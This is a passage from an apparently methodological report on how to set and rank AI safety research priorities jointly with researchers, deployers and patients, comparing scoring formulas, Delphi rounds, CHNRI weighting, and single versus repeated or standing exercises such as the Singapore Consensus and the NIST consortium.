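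> How many AI summaries can a nurse check in a shift before important errors get through, and does showing the original text change that number?

The researcher should also have a chance to object, perhaps because "important" needs a definition. The nurse can help define it by sorting a few real errors into those that would change a patient's care and those that would not.

Researchers need the same care when they turn a question into a measurement. A common measure for AI summaries is "faithfulness" to the original. The AI Verify Foundation points out that this can mean either that the original supports everything in the summary or that nothing in the summary contradicts the original. If a summary says that the patient felt no pain and the report does not mention pain, the summary fails by the first definition but passes by the second. A summary that describes two polyps correctly but omits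 the third could pass by both. The nurse would call that summary wrong, so researchers should show her some summaries that pass before they settle on a measure.

CIP's exercise shows how meaning can be lost on a larger scale. Its staff rewrote some statements with confusing grammar, and its published method includes no step for checking the new wording with the original writers. CIP also removed statements it could not act on, such as one saying that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This kept the vote practical, but it meant nobody could vote against building AI. An organiser who removes such answers should at least publish how many there were.

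The organiser can't check the rewritten questions with every participant when a survey is anonymous or has a thousand responses. It can invite respondents to leave contact details and check a sample of the questions with those who do. For the remaining questions, it can ask people in a similar position to the respondents, such as nurses from another ward, to read the original answers and say what each draft has left out. If a participant and a researcher still disagree about the wording, the organiser can put both versions forward for ranking.

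## Scoring and ranking the questions

An organiser who has collected and worded a hundred candidate questions still has to put them in order. The James Lind Alliance does this mainly through discussion at its final workshop. Experts in AI safety have more often used ratings and a formula, and many formulas exist. *Ideometrics* (Rudan and Sheikh, 2025) counts more than 70 methods for generating, judging and prioritising ideas. Different formulas can rank different questions first from the same ratings, so an organiser should choose the formula before seeing any ratings.

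### Averaged ratings

The simplest method is to ask people to rate each question, usually from 1 to 5, and take the mean:

> Score = sum of the ratings ÷ number of people who gave one

Ratings are hard to turn into a ranking when people rate everything highly, as they can. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 51 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. On average the experts agreed with all 50, and they disagreed in only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings. These results were useful for showing consensus, but they would give little help to a funder choosing which five projects to pay for.

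Making people divide a fixed budget forces them to choose. *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* (Rudan, 2025) describes a 2009 meeting at which the World Health Organization asked 16 representatives of funders to divide an imaginary $100 among research priorities. The average amounts ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, an eightfold difference. The representatives also ranked the priorities, with broadly consistent results.

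### Importance times tractability

In May 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published a survey that scored research problems both on how much they matter and on how much progress money could buy. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas. For each one, they asked experts how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements:

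- **Importance:** solving the sub-area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

They then multiplied the two averages:

> Promise = mean importance × mean tractability

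The highest possible score is 25. Multiplying the two ratings favors sub-areas that do fairly well on both. For example, two 4s make 16, while a 5 and a 3 make 15.

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them took part. They made 546 assessments, or about ten per person and five per sub-area. These four results show how much the scores can conceal:

| Rank and sub-area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
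|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 6. Previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 44. Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| 45. Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked sub-area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. If a fourth person had answered 3, it would have tied for fourth. The sixth-ranked sub-area may well be a safer choice for a funder, because 16 people rated it and they largely agreed.

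Access control ranked 44th because raters doubted that $10 million would achieve much in two years. It might have ranked near the top with ten times the money. O'Brien and colleagues therefore list such sub-areas separately for funders with larger budgets. Anyone reusing the method should put their own budget and deadline into the tractability statement.

The definition of importance matters just as much. A patient who cannot get a false entry out of a medical record has a serious problem, but one that is hard to connect with 100 deaths or a $10 billion loss. Raters who followed the definition would give a question about this problem a low score even if thousands of patients had it. A hospital exercise would need a definition that also covers smaller, common harms.

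Another limitation is that O'Brien and colleagues excluded 29 sub-areas from the published ranking because they received two or fewer ratings for importance or tractability. These include all 20 sub-areas on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Someone who saw only the top of the list could wrongly conclude that the experts had rated these sub-areas as unimportant. The shortage of ratings remained even after the team invited 45 more specialists in neglected categories. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science.

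The choice of raters could also have inflated some scores. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had written important papers in each sub-area, so many people may have rated their own field. This can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. Some specialists were still willing to be harsh, since the lowest-ranked sub-area averaged 2.00 for importance and 2.33 for tractability.

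The published top 15 also contains a mistake. O'Brien and colleagues say that every entry averages at least 4 on both measures, but the sub-areas in 11th and 12th place have tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. Applying the rule correctly still gives 15 sub-areas, but "Pluralistic value alignment" and a sub-area on transparency and communication protocols replace those two.

### Cost-effectiveness

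*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, uses a more complicated formula. Gekker and colleagues sent 30 interview invitations, held five interviews and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met at a workshop, suggested more projects and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, rated the effort each project would take. Finally, two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each of the resulting 68 projects.

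The formula combines all three kinds of information:

> Cost-effectiveness = mean importance ÷ (mean effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" represents the new project. If three teams already work on a problem, a fourth gets a quarter of the credit. This is a reasonable way to favour neglected problems, but it assumes all teams contribute equally, so a weak team reduces the score as much as an excellent one. It also misses confidential work inside companies and governments.

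A bigger influence on the results is how Gekker and colleagues treated the importance ratings. They replaced the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with –10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions that participants had seen beside each number. A panel of ten shows the effect:

| Ratings from ten people | Ordinary average | Average after remapping |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 4s | 4.0 | 10 |
| Seven 4s and three 5s | 4.3 | 37 |
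| Five 5s and five 3s | 4.0 | 50.5 |
| Five 5s and five 1s | 3.0 | 45 |

In practice, the remapped average mostly reflects the share of raters who gave a 5. If three raters move from 4 to 5, the score nearly quadruples. A project that half the panel loves and half considers worse than useless scores higher than one that everybody rates 4.

Using unequal steps makes sense because some projects probably are ten times as valuable as others, which a 1–5 scale cannot show. But the exact values matter a great deal when only a few people vote. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the remapping may amplify extreme ratings.

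The remapping probably decided which project came first. Individual ratings were not published, but the averages are precise enough to reconstruct some of them. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems came first with a score of 46.89. With no more than 14 raters, only one set of answers gives that figure: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Nine people therefore rated the project, and its ordinary average was 4.0. The third-placed project, on permissions for AI agents, scored 46.00. Together with the published measures of spread, that score fits only five 5s, five 4s and two 3s, an ordinary average of 4.25. Without the remapping, the third-placed project would have beaten the winner.

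The importance and cost-effectiveness lists also have very different projects at the top:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Sharing threat intelligence with AI labs | 46.75 (2nd) | 0.14 |
| Protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
| Specifications for top-tier security testing | 18.00 | 1.27 (3rd) |
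| Online hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 (1st) |

The hub scores less than a fifth as high as the deterrence strategy on importance, but it ranks first on cost-effectiveness because its combined figure for effort and existing work is about 4, compared with about 260 for the strategy. Someone with a small grant might sensibly build the hub. But a government would be unwise to ignore deterrence on that basis, because a cost-effectiveness ranking helps it choose the next project to start and doesn't show which problems it can leave unsolved.

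These rankings come from the appendix and do not fully match the summary. The summary's list of the ten most cost-effective areas leaves out auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score. It moves security testing up from third to second and adds background checks, which came 11th. A note in the appendix mentions the omission, but the summary does not. Auditing was apparently left out because it is already in the importance list, but two other areas appear in both lists. Irregular sells audits, so the omission does not obviously favour the authors who work there.

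The explanation of the method also wrongly lists two projects in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. By the published scores, only auditing made both. The other, a risk management framework for AI agents, came 11th for importance. The error does not change the final total of 18 priority areas.

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed technical researchers, and Gekker and colleagues consulted specialists in security, AI and policy. Both panels consisted of experts, so neither ranking shows what hospital managers or patients would have put first.

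### Delphi rounds

People sometimes disagree because they have understood a question differently. A Delphi study gives them a chance to find this out:

1. Participants rate each item alone and explain their ratings.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the ratings and reasons, without names.
3. Participants rate the items again, and the organiser may repeat the process.

The final score can still be an average, but participants know more by the time they give their last rating. Anonymity would be useful in a hospital exercise because a nurse could disagree with a manager without being identified. A drawback of exchanging reasons in writing is that people who write well may have more influence.

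*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts, carried out in late 2025. Of the 24 risks the experts rated, dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 16.6% for competition (12.0% to 21.6%). These intervals overlap considerably, so the order of the two risks is uncertain even with such a large panel.

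The study ranked risks but did not cover how much progress research could make on them. A funder could use it to judge importance but would need another source for tractability. The experts thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, but the panel included only experts.

More rounds of rating cannot fix an unsuitable scale. The experts also had to rate possible harm to AI systems on a scale that described harm to people and institutions. Many found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing more than a view of the risk. Patients might have similar trouble with a scale that makes sense only for large disasters.

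An organiser can also use a Delphi study to look for disagreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "Policy Delphi" with 29 European AI experts in 2024. The researchers used the first round to find the issues the experts disagreed on most, and asked about desirability and feasibility as well as importance. This approach probably suits a joint agenda better. A hospital manager and a patient may understand each other and still want different research, and an organiser who keeps asking them to reconsider could end up with a compromise that neither cares about.

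### Weighted criteria

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) developed a method that lets experts judge the research while other people decide what matters most. More than 200 published studies have used it, according to *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*.

Experts suggest research ideas, then judge each one by five standard criteria: whether research can answer the question, whether the answer would lead to an effective treatment or programme, whether anyone could deliver and afford it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would make health more equal. A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and an undecided answer as 0.5. An idea's score on each criterion is the average of these values, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Experts can leave an answer blank if they don't know enough, and blanks don't count towards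 the average.

The overall score is a weighted average, where S is the score for a criterion and w is its weight:

> Priority score = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + w₅S₅) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅)

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary average of the five scores. Patients, carers or members of the public can change the weights by ranking the criteria from 1 (most important) to 5. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, give the usual formula:

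> Weight = 3.00 ÷ mean rank

If people value all five criteria equally, each criterion has a mean rank of 3. A criterion with a mean rank of 2.47 gets a weight of 1.21, so it counts for 21% more than it would without weighting.

Even converting rankings of criteria into weights involves a choice of formula. In *Setting national research priorities for difficult-to-treat depression in the UK between 2021-2026*, 25 people, mostly patients and carers, gave five points to their top criterion and one to their last. The organisers divided each criterion's average points by three. Effectiveness averaged 4.08 points, so its weight was 1.36. With the usual formula, the same answers would have given it a mean rank of 1.92 and a weight of 1.56.

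The patients and carers gave the least weight to whether research could answer the question, which is the criterion researchers are best placed to judge.

The weights seem to make little difference. Yoshida and colleagues looked at 50 CHNRI exercises published between 2007 and 2016. In 38 of them, the organisers did not ask wider stakeholders for their views. In the others, weighting moved ideas up or down only a few places. It left the same 20 ideas at the top in a South African exercise on child health, and the same 15 in an Indian exercise on diseases that spread from animals.

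A calculation with the South African weights shows why. People there raised the weight of equality by 30% and lowered the weight of answerability by 19%. Suppose one idea scores 80 for equality and 60 for answerability, another scores 60 and 80, and both score 70 on everything else. They tie at 70 without weights, but with the weights the first gets about 71 and the second about 69. Typical scores in CHNRI exercises run from below 20 to above 90, so a two-point gap will rarely affect the ranking much.

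The method also includes a stronger tool, which is to set a minimum score on a criterion. If the public insists on at least 80 for equality, an idea that scores 60 drops out however well it does on the other criteria. But organisers have rarely used such thresholds, and Yoshida and colleagues say they did not explain them properly to participants. People typically set thresholds of 25% to 30%, which almost every idea passed.

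Wazny, Ravenscroft and colleagues tried to make public involvement easier by recruiting people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks (*Setting weights for fifteen CHNRI criteria at the global and regional level*, 2019). This could help an organiser find enough people, but it doesn't give the weights any more effect. Organisers in Malawi, Nigeria and Zimbabwe involved people more directly in setting priorities for research on preventing mothers from passing HIV to their children. They let people living with HIV and frontline health workers suggest and score research ideas alongside researchers and officials. If the organisers of an AI exercise want patients to affect the result, they should do something similar, at least when asking about importance.

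### How to combine groups that disagree

When several groups rate the same questions, the organiser has to decide how much weight to give each group's ratings. Suppose 12 researchers, five hospital managers and three patients rate the importance of three questions about an AI note-taking assistant. The ratings below are invented.

| Question | Researchers (12) | Deployers (5) | Affected people (3) | Pooled average | Equal group weights |
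|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. How can developers make the model invent fewer symptoms? | **4.5** | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.9** | 3.5 |
| B. How many notes must a hospital check to notice a decline? | 3.0 | **4.8** | 4.0 | 3.6 | **3.9** |
| C. How can patients remove false entries that other systems have copied? | 2.5 | 2.0 | **5.0** | 2.8 | 3.2 |

A pooled average counts all 20 people equally, and question A wins because researchers make up most of the panel. If the three group scores are averaged with equal weight, question B wins. With separate lists, each group has its own winner, and question C gets a place it would not get under either combined score.

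Pooling counts each person equally, so researchers get more weight here mostly because they were easier to recruit. It makes sense only if the group sizes are meaningful, as they would be in a random sample of everyone affected. Giving each group equal weight avoids this problem, but each patient then has four times the influence of a researcher, so one unusual patient can matter a lot. If one patient had rated question B as 1 instead of 4, question B's lead over question A would have shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1. The result also depends on how the organiser defines the groups. Splitting the managers into clinical and financial managers would give deployers half of the total weight instead of a third.

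Real groups can differ about this much. In a companion paper to Yoshida and colleagues' review, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) reanalysed a CHNRI exercise in which 91 people scored 205 ideas on newborn health. Researchers and non-researchers had only ten of their top 20 ideas in common, and people based in rich countries shared eight with those based in poorer ones. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the groups were fairly small. The non-researchers were professionals such as policymakers and health workers, so the study does not show how much patients' choices would differ.

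A joint AI exercise should publish a separate importance list for each group and, if it needs a single order, combine them using equal group weights announced beforehand. A funder with enough money could pay for the top question on each list and the overall winner. Researchers should rate tractability separately. If they think a team could not solve question C in two years, the funder should tell the patients so and explain why, or offer a larger budget, rather than let a low tractability score quietly lower the question's rank.

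### How to report disagreement and small samples

Every score should appear with its number of raters, as it does in O'Brien and colleagues' tables. Their first- and sixth-ranked sub-areas both scored 4.25 for tractability, but the first had 4 raters and the sixth had 16. With 16 raters, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0 to 4.5. With four, it would run from about 3.5 to the top of the scale, even if their scores were as close together as an average of 4.25 allows. Both intervals assume that the raters resemble a random sample of experts, a generous assumption given that nine in ten of the people invited did not take part.

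Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens examined how many raters are enough by drawing repeated random samples from their 91 scorers and comparing each sample's top 20 ideas with the full group's. Samples of 15 typically reproduced 12 of the 20, samples of 55 reproduced 15, and larger samples did little better. These figures come from one health exercise and may not carry over to AI. They suggest that a panel of 14 can find many of the strongest candidates but cannot reliably put them in exact order. A larger sample also doesn't correct for a biased choice of raters, since a ranking by 55 researchers still reflects only researchers' priorities.

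When scores are close, an organiser could publish broad tiers, such as "fund first" and "consider next". Questions with too few ratings should go in their own visible category, so that nobody mistakes a lack of raters for a low score. The share of "I don't know" answers is also useful. It reached 25.5% for one practice in Schuett and colleagues' survey, which may mean that the statement was unclear or that the panel lacked the right expertise.

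A ranking should report disagreement separately from the average, because an average can make a divided panel look lukewarm. The sub-area placed 45th in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking averaged 3.33 for tractability, but its variance, a measure of spread, was 2.97. For comparison, the variance would be about 4 if half of a large panel answered 1 and half answered 5. Some of the 12 raters must have thought the sub-area a very good investment and others a hopeless one, and a funder would want to hear from both groups.

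Reports can show how much raters disagreed in several ways. Gekker and colleagues shade each project from white to red according to how far its ratings spread on the original 1–5 scale, and give the figures in an appendix. CHNRI exercises often report average expert agreement, the share of people who gave the most common answer. This is easy to understand but ignores how the other answers are divided. If six people out of ten say yes, agreement is 60% whether the other four all say no or split between no and undecided. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* uses a measure that takes every answer into account, which gives 0.51 in the first case and 0.39 in the second. For a panel of 20, printing how many people in each group gave each rating would be simpler and clearer.

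Finally, an organiser can recalculate the ranking with a different formula and see which questions stay near the top. In Gekker and colleagues' results, protocols for auditing AI companies were the only project in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. That makes them a fairly safe choice for a funder who trusts the panel but is unsure which formula to use.

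## Choosing between a single exercise, repeated rounds and a standing group

A ranked list of research questions starts going out of date as soon as it appears. An organiser can accept this and run a single exercise, repeat the exercise at intervals, or set up a standing group of participants who meet over months or years and advise on priorities as the research proceeds.

| | Single exercise | Repeated rounds | Standing group |
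|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | Suits topics that change slowly | Suits topics that change noticeably within a year or two | Suits topics that change within months |
| Trust | Participants may never hear what came of their work | People can check what happened to the last list before they help with the next | Trust can grow over many meetings, but members may come to think like the researchers |
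| Cost | One bill, about £60,000 for the heart partnership | A bill for every round, smaller if the organiser reuses the old list | Smaller sums that never stop, plus a coordinator |
| Continuity of people | None after the workshop | Organisers tend to stay while participants change | Members stay and learn, though some drop out |

The heart partnership ran a single exercise, which was reasonable because a good question about heart surgery in 2022 is probably still a good question now. AI changes much faster, which is the main reason to consider repeated rounds or a standing group.

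### How much AI changes during one exercise

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time it would take a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. The growth during an exercise is therefore:

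> Growth = 2^(length in months ÷ 3.6)

| Length of exercise | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 12 months (the James Lind Alliance's lower estimate) | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 18 months (its upper estimate) | 5.0 | 32 times |
| 20 months (the heart partnership) | 5.6 | 47 times |

Suppose an organiser had started in March 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, and had taken as long as the heart partnership did. The list would have come out in November 2026, when public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR measured the newer models on harder tasks, but the participants would clearly have ranked questions about much less capable systems than those in use when the list was published.

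A longer time horizon does not make clinical notes 32 times better, though. METR mostly uses software tasks, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that real work inside OpenAI and Google shows much slower growth than such benchmarks do. That may be right, but the 18-month exercise is still too slow, because a lot can change in seven months even on the evidence that sceptics prefer. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

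Some questions survive this better than others. The periods below are guesses about the hospital note-taking assistant, but the order is probably right.

| Question | What would make it out of date | Likely life |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the assistant invent symptoms? | A new version of the model | Months |
| How can developers make it invent fewer? | A developer solves the problem, or changes how the model works | A year or so |
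| How many notes must a hospital check to notice a decline? | A different way of auditing | Several years |
| Do doctors who sign forty drafts a day still read them? | Hospitals stop asking doctors to sign | Several years |
| How can patients remove a false entry that other systems have copied? | New laws or new record systems | Many years |

Patients and staff tend to ask questions that stay relevant longer, about people, hospitals and laws, so their part of a joint agenda may well outlast the researchers' part. Some of their questions could become more pressing as the software improves. If errors become rare, doctors will probably read the software's drafts less carefully, and a hospital will have to sample more notes to find a mistake.

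The biggest weakness of an old list is likely to be the questions it leaves out. If the supplier updates the assistant so that it sends referrals as well as drafting notes, people will have questions that nobody could have submitted a year earlier. An organiser can only collect those by asking again.

### The Singapore Consensus, 2025 and 2026

The Singapore Consensus is a useful example of repeated rounds in AI safety, with not quite 13 months between the two meetings.

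In the first round of *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft using the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen other research agendas and frameworks. The committee sent the draft to everyone attending the meeting on 26 April 2025, where more than 100 people discussed it. The draft then went through several rounds of revision in response to written and in-person comments. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore's IMDA called the result a "living document" that would change with the technology and with feedback from governments, industry and civil society.

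For the second round, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the 2025 text. The draft went to a steering committee of 14 and to all participants, who met on 18 and 19 May 2026. The new version came out in July.

The Singapore exercise went from meeting to publication in two months, which is very fast. This was possible partly because neither round included an open survey, so nobody had to sort a thousand answers. The drawback is that participants spent their time improving a list that other people had drafted.

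The same few people also provided most of the continuity. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee sat on the 2026 steering committee, and two of the three lead writers had worked on the earlier text. But only about 35 of the 120 people named in 2026 had contributed in 2025. Most of the newcomers therefore had to work from the old list as written, and the people who remembered the arguments behind it were mostly those revising it.

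The most visible change between the versions is the greater prominence of "societal resilience", which means preparing society to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse. The 2025 version covered it in the last subsection of an area on controlling systems after release. The 2026 version made it a fourth area, alongside risk assessment, development and control. Bengio and colleagues explain that a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

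Part of this change is rearrangement. The 2025 version listed monitoring the wider AI ecosystem under control, for example, and the 2026 version moved it. But the new area adds a section on the infrastructure and institutions that AI agents will need. Elsewhere, the 2026 version made finding unknown risks before release more urgent because chatbots had supported vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans, in some cases involving suicide.

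The other large addition is a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which companies had begun to deploy widely since the first meeting. The report compares developers' documents and published research with standards, laws and official guidance, and draws ten principles from practices that several sources had independently adopted or recommended. The planning committee, the participants and other experts reviewed successive drafts.

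The companion report calls its findings exploratory, because developers and governments agree less about agents than about older AI risks. "Industry practice" here also mostly means developers' practice. The report gives deployers their own instructions, although hospitals and banks had no part in writing it. In a third round, some deployers could report whether they can follow the instructions, and any they can't follow would make good research questions.

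Neither version ranks its priorities. Bengio and colleagues report high agreement about what matters but concede that contributors disagree about how to prioritise it. Without a ranking, readers cannot tell whether a question rose or fell in priority between 2025 and 2026. The summary of key updates lists additions and changes of emphasis, but no questions that research has answered. That may be fair after one year, but if every round adds questions and none removes any, the agenda will eventually be too long to help anyone choose between questions.

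### Refreshing a ten-year-old list in children's emergency medicine

Health research offers a much slower example. In 2015 a research network for children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland published priorities from a two-stage survey of its own health professionals, without involving families. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, researchers have since addressed most of those priorities, so the network set new ones, this time with patients and parents, using the James Lind Alliance's method.

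The refresh took ten months, from December 2023 to September 2024. The organisers collected 655 questions from 338 people, about a third of them patients or family members. They reduced these to 46 for a second survey, which 542 people completed. They then took 18 to an online workshop, where 12 patients and carers and 15 health professionals agreed on a top ten. The first question on the list is how to spot serious infection in babies and children.

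Before the second survey, the organisers carried over any priority from the 2015 list that research had not answered well enough. This takes little work and keeps important questions from disappearing merely because nobody sent them in again. Singapore could do the same and note beside each old question what has happened to it.

The organisers wanted children on the steering group, but the tight timetable put its meetings in school hours. They consulted a young people's advisory group in the evenings instead, and it reviewed the publicity, the questions and the wording. A standing group can evidently make a hurried round more inclusive.

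Halfway through, the organisers also noticed that a question about care for people with darker skin ranked high among professionals but lower among patients and families, only 9% of whom belonged to ethnic groups other than White. When they analysed all respondents from those groups separately, the question ranked fifth. They told the workshop participants this, but most of them were also White, and the question did not reach the top ten. Organisers who repeat an exercise can at least recruit more people from underrepresented groups before the next round.

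The families joined after nearly a decade of change in medicine, so any difference between the old list and the new one could be due to their input or to those changes. An organiser could separate the two effects by, for example, having a panel of the original kind rank the new questions as well.

The organisers expect to use the list for at least five years, and elsewhere speak of a decade. That is sensible for sepsis and asthma, but in AI five years would be nearly 17 doublings at METR's current rate. The journal article came out in June 2026, almost 21 months after the workshop. After a delay that long, many questions about a particular AI model would be out of date. Organisers of an AI exercise should post the list online within days rather than wait for the journal article.

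### AI-Multiply's public group

A standing group doesn't have to wait for the next round. AI-Multiply, a British research project, uses AI and health records to study people who have several long-term conditions and take many medicines. Thompson, Bartle and colleagues (2025), in *Public and Patient Involvement in Artificial Intelligence and Big Data Healthcare Research*, evaluated its UK-wide public group, which began with 30 members. (A London charity recruited a second group of 22, which the evaluation does not cover.)

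The group started with online workshops on AI and data science. Each of the project's five strands of work then held at least one session with members, usually an hour long. Midway through the project, the organisers added informal fortnightly meetings where junior researchers tried out their ideas.

Two members also joined the meetings where engineers prepared the data. The public involvement lead chose one who knew about AI and one who knew about data. They attended alternate meetings and kept each other informed. The researchers had feared that this would disrupt technical discussion, but they later invited both members to comment on papers, co-write some of them and help shape grant applications.

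Thompson and colleagues evaluated the group with several tools that an AI safety exercise could easily copy:

- A survey called CUBE asked members to rate sessions from 1 to 10 on how strong a voice they had, how many ways there were to take part, whose concerns the session addressed and how willing the researchers were to change.
- Feedback forms recorded what members and researchers thought straight after a session.
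- An impact log recorded what researchers hoped to get from a session and what they did about members' suggestions afterwards.

The log is the most valuable of these because it records decisions as well as feelings. Members' ratings were mostly high, but their written comments were less positive and included two complaints that the ratings alone would not have shown. One member wanted to know which suggestions the researchers had not used and why, and another found an hour rushed.

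The main finding was that members and researchers differed on what AI should predict. Members suggested quality of life, patient satisfaction and periods of wellness, while researchers were interested in hospital readmissions and deaths. The health records could support the researchers' ideas but held nothing on quality of life, wellness or independence. Members were surprised to learn how fragmented the records were, with no links to dentists or pharmacists, for example. They kept running into the same gaps in the records when they proposed questions for simulated clinical trials, so the project developed a traffic-light system to show how feasible each suggestion was.

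The traffic-light ratings were honest and probably prevented some frustration. But they sort ideas by the data that already exist, so what patients most want to know may be rated red only because nobody recorded it. A funder should collect the red ideas and turn them into questions about data collection, such as how a clinic could record periods of wellness without much extra work.

This evidence covers one health project and comes from the team that ran it. Some surveys drew as few as eight responses, people who left the group could not give their views, and the researchers' interviews are still to come. Thompson and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such involvement improves the impact of research. The disagreement over outcomes is better supported than the ratings, because the project's logs recorded it as it happened.

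The evaluation also suggests a general problem with standing groups. Most of the members already had experience of research involvement, and the two who attended the data meetings also had technical knowledge. Such people are very useful, but with each year in the group they become less like patients who have no technical knowledge. Replacing about a third of the members each year would bring in new complaints while keeping enough people who remember the earlier decisions.

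### The American AI consortium

Organisations can form a standing group too. The US standards agency NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023, with deployers among its members. The founding members listed by NIST (2024) include seven banks, the health providers Kaiser Permanente and Cleveland Clinic, the technology departments of California and Kansas, and the New York Public Library. They also include the National Fair Housing Alliance and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

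On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting the use of American AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of a continuing shift under President Trump. The more than 280 organisations that belonged to the old consortium must sign an amended agreement to stay. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, updated at the end of July, said that activities should "resume in earnest" in August 2026.

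One of the consortium's six planned task groups comes close to joint agenda-setting. It will identify and prioritise gaps and open questions in the science of AI evaluation, with input from different sectors and kinds of organisation. If the banks and hospitals take part, they could influence what NIST and its partners study next.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether they did. Individuals cannot join, so a patient or a nurse would need an organisation to name them in its agreement. Members may describe the consortium publicly only in a short approved text, and NIST wants to clear any opinion article before it appears. These rules fit poorly with NIST's promise at the consortium's launch that the work would be open and transparent. Confidentiality may help a bank to talk about its failures, but the task group could still publish its list of gaps and note which kinds of member ranked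 each one highly.

In November 2026, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST plans another task group, on AI agents, for organisations that develop and evaluate them. The reported plans do not mention deployers, such as banks, although they are also affected when an agent fails. NIST also plans a lasting "community of interest" on AI incidents, following a single workshop in May. More than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) The road map sets no deadlines.

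A standing group appears to last only as long as its sponsor stays interested in it. NIST chose some of the consortium's new focus areas to fit current domestic priorities, and a later government could choose others. Before asking people to commit several years, an organiser should put in writing the group's purpose, minimum duration and budget, and who may change them.

### A workable order

For a product like the note-taking assistant, the best choice is probably to combine a quick first round, a small standing group to keep the list current, and another full round after about two years. The proposed timetable below draws on the health cases.

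| Stage | When | Who joins | What they settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick scoping | Month 1 | A steering group of patients, staff and hospital managers, with a researcher and someone who knows the records | The scope, the data to keep and the reasons for revising early |
| Open collection | Months 2 and 3 | Anyone the assistant affects | Which problems go forward as candidate questions |
| Ranking | Months 4 to 6 | Survey respondents, then a balanced workshop | A dated list, with questions about the software kept apart from longer-lived ones |
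| Scheduled review | Every six months | A standing group drawn from the steering group and the workshop | Which questions to keep, reword, add or drop |
| New full round | After two years | Mostly new participants, with a few from the standing group | The whole list, starting with what happened to the old one |

Six months is tight, given that the emergency medicine refresh kept each of its two surveys open for eight weeks, and sorting the answers and checking the evidence took up most of the three months between them. An AI safety exercise could save time by using language models for the first sort and limiting each survey to four weeks. Shorter surveys miss people who are busy or hard to reach, so the organiser should leave the collection form open permanently and save late answers for the next review.

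Reviews can take much less work than the first round. The standing group could spend most of its time on questions about the software and look at longer-lived questions only once a year. For a review, the group would need the new answers from the collection form, recent incident reports and a short summary of new research, and an afternoon should often be enough.

The scoping stage should include patients and staff because decisions about data come early and are hard to reverse. Suppose a research team begins by collecting signed clinical notes from ten hospitals. A nurse who joins six months later asks how often doctors correct the assistant's drafts. The team would need to compare the drafts with the signed notes, but the hospitals may have deleted the drafts. If she had joined in the first month, the team could have asked the hospitals to keep them.

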